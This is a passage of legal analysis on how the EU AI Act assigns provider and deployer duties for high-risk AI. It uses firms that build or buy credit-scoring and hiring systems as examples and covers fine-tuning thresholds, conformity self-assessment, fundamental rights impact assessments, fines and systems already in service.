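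If a company published the screener under its own name as part of its business, the company is probably the provider. Article 2(12) does not exempt it, because it designed the screener for hiring and placed it on the market. The firm using the screener is then a deployer. Even if the publisher is outside the EU, the firm is not an importer, because an importer must place a system on the market and the firm only uses it.

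Responsibility is less clear if a volunteer published the screener. Without commercial activity, the volunteer did not place it on the market. The volunteer might still have put it into service, because Article 3(11) covers supplying a system "directly to the deployer" for first use and does not mention commercial activity. But offering a public download is arguably not supplying a deployer directly. If the volunteer did neither, the volunteer is not a provider, and the firm may not be one either.

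A high-risk system would then have no provider to assess its compliance, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. A court could avoid this by treating the firm's installation and configuration as development, but that would go beyond the ordinary meaning of the word. It would also make providers harder to distinguish from deployers, since most deployers configure the systems they buy.

Few firms are likely to run such a screener unchanged for long. They may connect it to their applicant database, replace its model or rewrite its scoring criteria. Extensive changes before first use could amount to developing a new system. After first use, the screener is in service, so the firm could become the provider under Article 25(1) by adding its logo or making a substantial modification.

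However, the definition of substantial modification is hard to apply here because it refers to changes that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and a volunteer is unlikely to have carried out such an assessment. Schnurr identifies the same gap for general-purpose systems, which also lack an initial assessment.

A publisher might also label the screener "for research only". If the publisher had placed it on the market without a high-risk purpose, a firm that used it on real applicants would change the screener's purpose and would probably become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The label would have to match the rest of the documentation, including any examples.

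### Fine-tuning and models used only internally

Whether fine-tuning makes a firm the provider of the model is a separate question from whether it makes the firm the provider of the system. In May 2025, White & Case still considered it unclear how much fine-tuning it takes to create a new general-purpose model. Two months later, the Commission answered with the one-third computing test in its guidelines, which it announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

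Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that threshold, as a rough calculation shows. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold would be about 2.1 × 10²³. If a firm fine-tuned the model with three passes over 5,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one millionth of the original training compute.

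The test does not determine who provides the hiring system. A firm that buys a finished ranker could become its provider after very little fine-tuning if, for example, the new data made the ranker less accurate for older applicants and the vendor had not planned for this. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data among the changes that may affect compliance.

A firm that exceeds the one-third threshold may still benefit from Recital 97's relief for models used only internally, unless the model poses systemic risk. A manufacturer that heavily retrains a model to search its own maintenance manuals might qualify, but a bank that uses such a model to score loan applicants would not, because the scores affect the applicants' rights and are probably essential to its lending.

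Schnurr considers the conditions for this relief hard to apply because a model's role can change gradually. The manufacturer's search tool, for example, might become essential to a repair service that the company sells, even though customers never use the tool directly. Recital 97 would then no longer relieve the manufacturer of the duties of a model provider.

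## What a provider must do that a deployer need not

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system must show that the system complies before using it on any applicant, while a bank that buys a finished system can leave most of that work to its vendor. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans with PyTorch and uses it only on people who apply to it for personal loans. That bank is both provider and deployer. A second bank, which licenses a scoring system that a vendor has already assessed and runs it unchanged, is only a deployer. Both must comply from 2 December 2027.

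This assumes that the builder's tool is an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude "simple prediction systems", but *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the line between AI and simpler statistical methods is still unclear. A bank might therefore be able to argue that a basic scorecard is not an AI system, but it almost certainly could not argue this for a neural network.

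### The two lists of duties

*Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out most of the provider's duties, and *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) sets out most of the deployer's. The builder has to meet both sets.

| Duty | Builder | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15) | Yes | No, the vendor does |
| Run a quality management system (Article 17) | Yes | No |
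| Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years (Articles 11 and 18) | Yes | No |
| Assess conformity, sign the EU declaration and affix the CE marking (Articles 43, 47 and 48) | Yes | No |
| Register the system in the EU database (Article 49) | Yes | No, unless it is a public body |
| Run post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Yes | No, but it passes relevant information to the vendor |
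| Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and check the input data it controls (Article 26) | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Yes | Yes |
| Tell applicants about the system (Article 26) | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Yes | Yes |

A deployer that buys an AI system still has much to do. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes deployers who assume compliance is the vendor's job and cannot show how they use, monitor and log their systems.

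Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before subjecting workers to a high-risk system. This duty matters more for hiring and staff appraisal than for credit. Loan officers use the scoring tool, but it does not assess them, so the duty may not apply to either bank.

### The builder's work before first use

Under Article 9, the builder must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through the system's design where it can, and keep reviewing them while the system is in use. For example, a model that penalises gaps in employment could give lower scores to many women who took parental leave. The builder must test for such effects against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

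Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A bank's past loans show only how accepted applicants repaid, and little about the people the bank refused. The builder must identify such gaps and say how it will deal with them. It has one advantage over a vendor, because its data come from its own customers. Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting where it will operate is presumed to meet the requirement to take that setting into account.

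The builder may, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to check for bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The European Union gave deployers a similar permission in the Digital Omnibus, so the buyer may run such checks too, but the new provision does not require it to.

The system must also record events automatically, be appropriately accurate and resist attacks, including those made through pre-trained components. Under Article 14, the design must let loan officers understand a score, disregard it and stay aware that they may trust it too much.

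The builder must then document all this. According to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, Annex IV requires the documentation to include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, accuracy for particular groups, signed and dated test reports, and a description of any third-party tools. The builder would therefore have to list PyTorch and its version.

How much the builder must document depends on what counts as part of the system. The scoring model may exchange data with the bank's customer database, fraud filter and loan-approval software. Slaughter and May point out that a wider system boundary means more risk management, logging and documentation, and that the Commission's draft guidelines do not explain where a single system begins and ends.

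### Self-assessment

No outside body has to approve the builder's system. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, the provider follows the internal procedure in Annex VI. The builder:

- verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements;
- verifies that the development process and the post-market monitoring match the documentation.

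This route is open even if no harmonised standards exist. But providers of biometric systems need an outside body to assess their systems if they cannot apply such standards in full. The Commission could extend outside assessment to credit scoring by delegated act.

After the assessment, the builder signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. It also registers the system and adds a CE marking, which may be digital and visible only to its loan officers.

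Market surveillance authorities can check a provider's self-assessment. They can get full access to the documentation and data sets where they need it. They can also ask for the source code, but only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

### When one bank holds both roles

Some of the duties look strange when the builder is both provider and deployer. Under Article 13, it must write instructions that give its contact details, the system's accuracy, foreseeable misuses and the oversight measures. Under Article 26, it must then follow those instructions. If the system turns out not to comply, the builder must, as provider, inform itself as deployer.

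The instructions still have some use, because the data scientists who built the system are rarely the people who decide on loans. They also help to define the system's intended purpose, and an authority can compare them with what the loan officers actually do. But a bank that builds for itself has no buyer to complain about vague instructions or inflated accuracy figures, so it can write the instructions to suit itself. Giving the review to a team that did not build the system would restore some of the scrutiny a buyer provides, though the Act does not require a separate team.

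The incident-reporting rules show that the drafters were thinking mainly of products for sale. Article 73(1) covers systems "placed on the Union market", so read literally it does not apply to the builder, which has only put its system into service. The drafters probably did not intend this, because Article 73(9) mentions systems put into service and Article 17 requires every provider to have procedures for reporting serious incidents. In any case, the builder would have to inform the authority as a deployer under Article 26(5).

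For credit scoring, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by ethnic origin. A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Both banks must assess how their systems would affect fundamental rights before they first use them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* imposes this duty on public bodies, on private bodies that provide public services, and on every deployer of a system for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a CV ranker does not have this duty.

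The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

The Article 27 assessment overlaps with the builder's risk management under Article 9. Article 9 concerns risks that the system's design or technical information can reduce, while Article 27 also covers the bank's procedures. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an existing assessment by the provider, so the builder can probably reuse much of its own work. Since July 2026, both banks can also copy in or refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessments.

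### What existing bank governance covers

Banks already have to follow EU rules on internal governance, and doing so also satisfies some of their duties under the AI Act. Under Article 17(4), a bank that complies with those rules counts as having a quality management system, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Following the governance rules also meets the deployer's duty to monitor the system. The bank keeps the technical documentation and logs with its other regulatory records.

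For credit scoring, the builder can also include post-market monitoring in its existing systems if they give equivalent protection. It can combine its AI risk management with the internal risk procedures that EU law already requires. Its financial supervisor will normally also enforce the AI Act for the scoring system.

The builder has no such shortcut for the remaining provider duties. It must still meet the technical requirements, assess conformity, sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and register the system. Both banks must still carry out the Article 27 assessment and inform applicants.

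The relief is only for regulated financial institutions, so a retailer that builds a scoring tool for its instalment plans may not get it. Article 17(4) is not limited to credit systems, so a bank that builds a CV ranker could apparently rely on it too. However, the provision on post-market monitoring covers only systems in point 5 of Annex III.

### Fines

Breaches of Article 16 and Article 26 carry the same maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. The lower of the two amounts applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also to slightly larger "small mid-caps". A small lender with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face at most €600,000.

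The builder is therefore more exposed to fines because it has more duties to breach, not because the maximum fine is higher. The maximum fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors such as negligence, the number of people affected and the firm's efforts to limit the harm.

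Article 99(4) does not include Article 27 in its list of breaches. Member States must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a bank that skips the Article 27 impact assessment could be penalised, but the penalty will depend on national law.

### Getting information about open-source parts

The builder has to document a system that is partly other people's work, and may have no right to their help. The written agreements that Article 25(4) requires do not cover open-source libraries, so PyTorch's maintainers have no duty under it to help the builder. This matters little for a library, because the code is public and the builder supplied the training data itself.

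The data requirements are harder to meet when the system includes a pre-trained model. Suppose the bank adds an open language model that reads bank statements and sorts spending into categories for the score. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training data, and Annex IV requires the provider to document, where relevant, where the data came from. But the bank didn't choose the model's training data and probably cannot inspect them.

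The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so on the article's wording the bank and the model's developer need a written agreement. But Article 53(2) exempts developers of many open models from giving integrators documentation, and the Act contains no rule on how the two provisions fit together. Perhaps the developer need not prepare general documentation but must still agree on specific help for high-risk uses. It is hard to see how a developer could make such an agreement with every firm that downloads its model, and unclear whether a licence and a published model card could count as one. This uncertainty matters more since July 2026, when legislators added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list of offences with the €15 million or 3% ceiling.

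CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) acknowledges that a provider may be unable to identify all its upstream suppliers, let alone contract with them. It proposes passing information through existing contracts, supported by public disclosure, confidential exchange and disclosure to regulators. Public disclosure is likely to be the most useful of these for someone who has only downloaded a model.

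A firm that takes over an existing AI system is in a better position. Under Article 25(2), in the European Commission's consolidated version, the initial provider must supply:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The initial provider's duties to the new provider under Article 25(2) arise only if the new provider rebranded, substantially modified or repurposed the system. Trade secrets remain protected, and the duties do not apply if the initial provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An organisation that builds on PyTorch cannot invoke Article 25(2) against PyTorch's maintainers, because a library is not an AI system.

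An integrator can start by reading the model card, the public summary of training data and the source code, and recording the exact version it uses. It can then test the component inside the finished system, for example to see whether the language model misreads statements from foreign banks more often than domestic ones. Testing can reveal such errors but cannot establish what was in the training data. Because the integrator alone signs the declaration, it should choose a better-documented component if the missing information prevents it from showing compliance.

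### Systems already in service

A builder that starts using its system before 2 December 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the system's design. The exemption in the amended Article 111(2) covers "operators", which includes both providers and deployers, so it would also apply to the buyer if the buyer's system was already on the market or in service before that date. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

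The cut-off date is ambiguous because Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but parts of that chapter apply from different dates. For credit scoring, the sensible reading is 2 December 2027, when the classification rules and the main duties begin to apply. Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus supports this reading, since it describes the exemption as covering systems that were in use before the relevant provisions apply.

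According to the same recital, if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could perhaps use this to extend an unchanged scoring system to new branches. A significant design change ends the exemption and requires a full conformity assessment.

Retraining is difficult to classify. A bank that refits the same model every quarter on recent loans changes the model's behaviour but arguably not its design. Adding a language model that reads bank statements looks much more like a design change. The definition of substantial modification is of limited use here, because it relies on comparing a change with an initial conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had.

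### Whether the duties discourage in-house building

A vendor can spread the cost of one assessment over many customers, while the builder pays for an assessment that only it will use. Critics can reasonably argue that this pushes firms to buy products, even if an open-source system would suit their applicants better. The Act has no lighter regime for internal tools, though it allows smaller firms simplified documentation and quality management.

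The size of this effect is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus mentions a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a risk that implementation costs will rise significantly, but the recitals that make these points give no amounts. They attribute the problems to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities, which affect vendors as well as in-house teams.

The main argument against exempting internal tools is that a person wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whether the bank built the system or bought it. An exemption would also let a bank avoid assessment by building its system in-house. Large lenders are best able to do that, and they screen the most applicants.

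This reply is convincing for data quality, testing, human oversight and monitoring, which directly affect how the system treats people, but less so for the formalities that the Act takes from product law. A CE marking on an internal screen, or a notice from a bank to itself, does little to protect applicants. Legislators could drop some of these formalities for in-house systems without reducing protection much, but they did not in July 2026.
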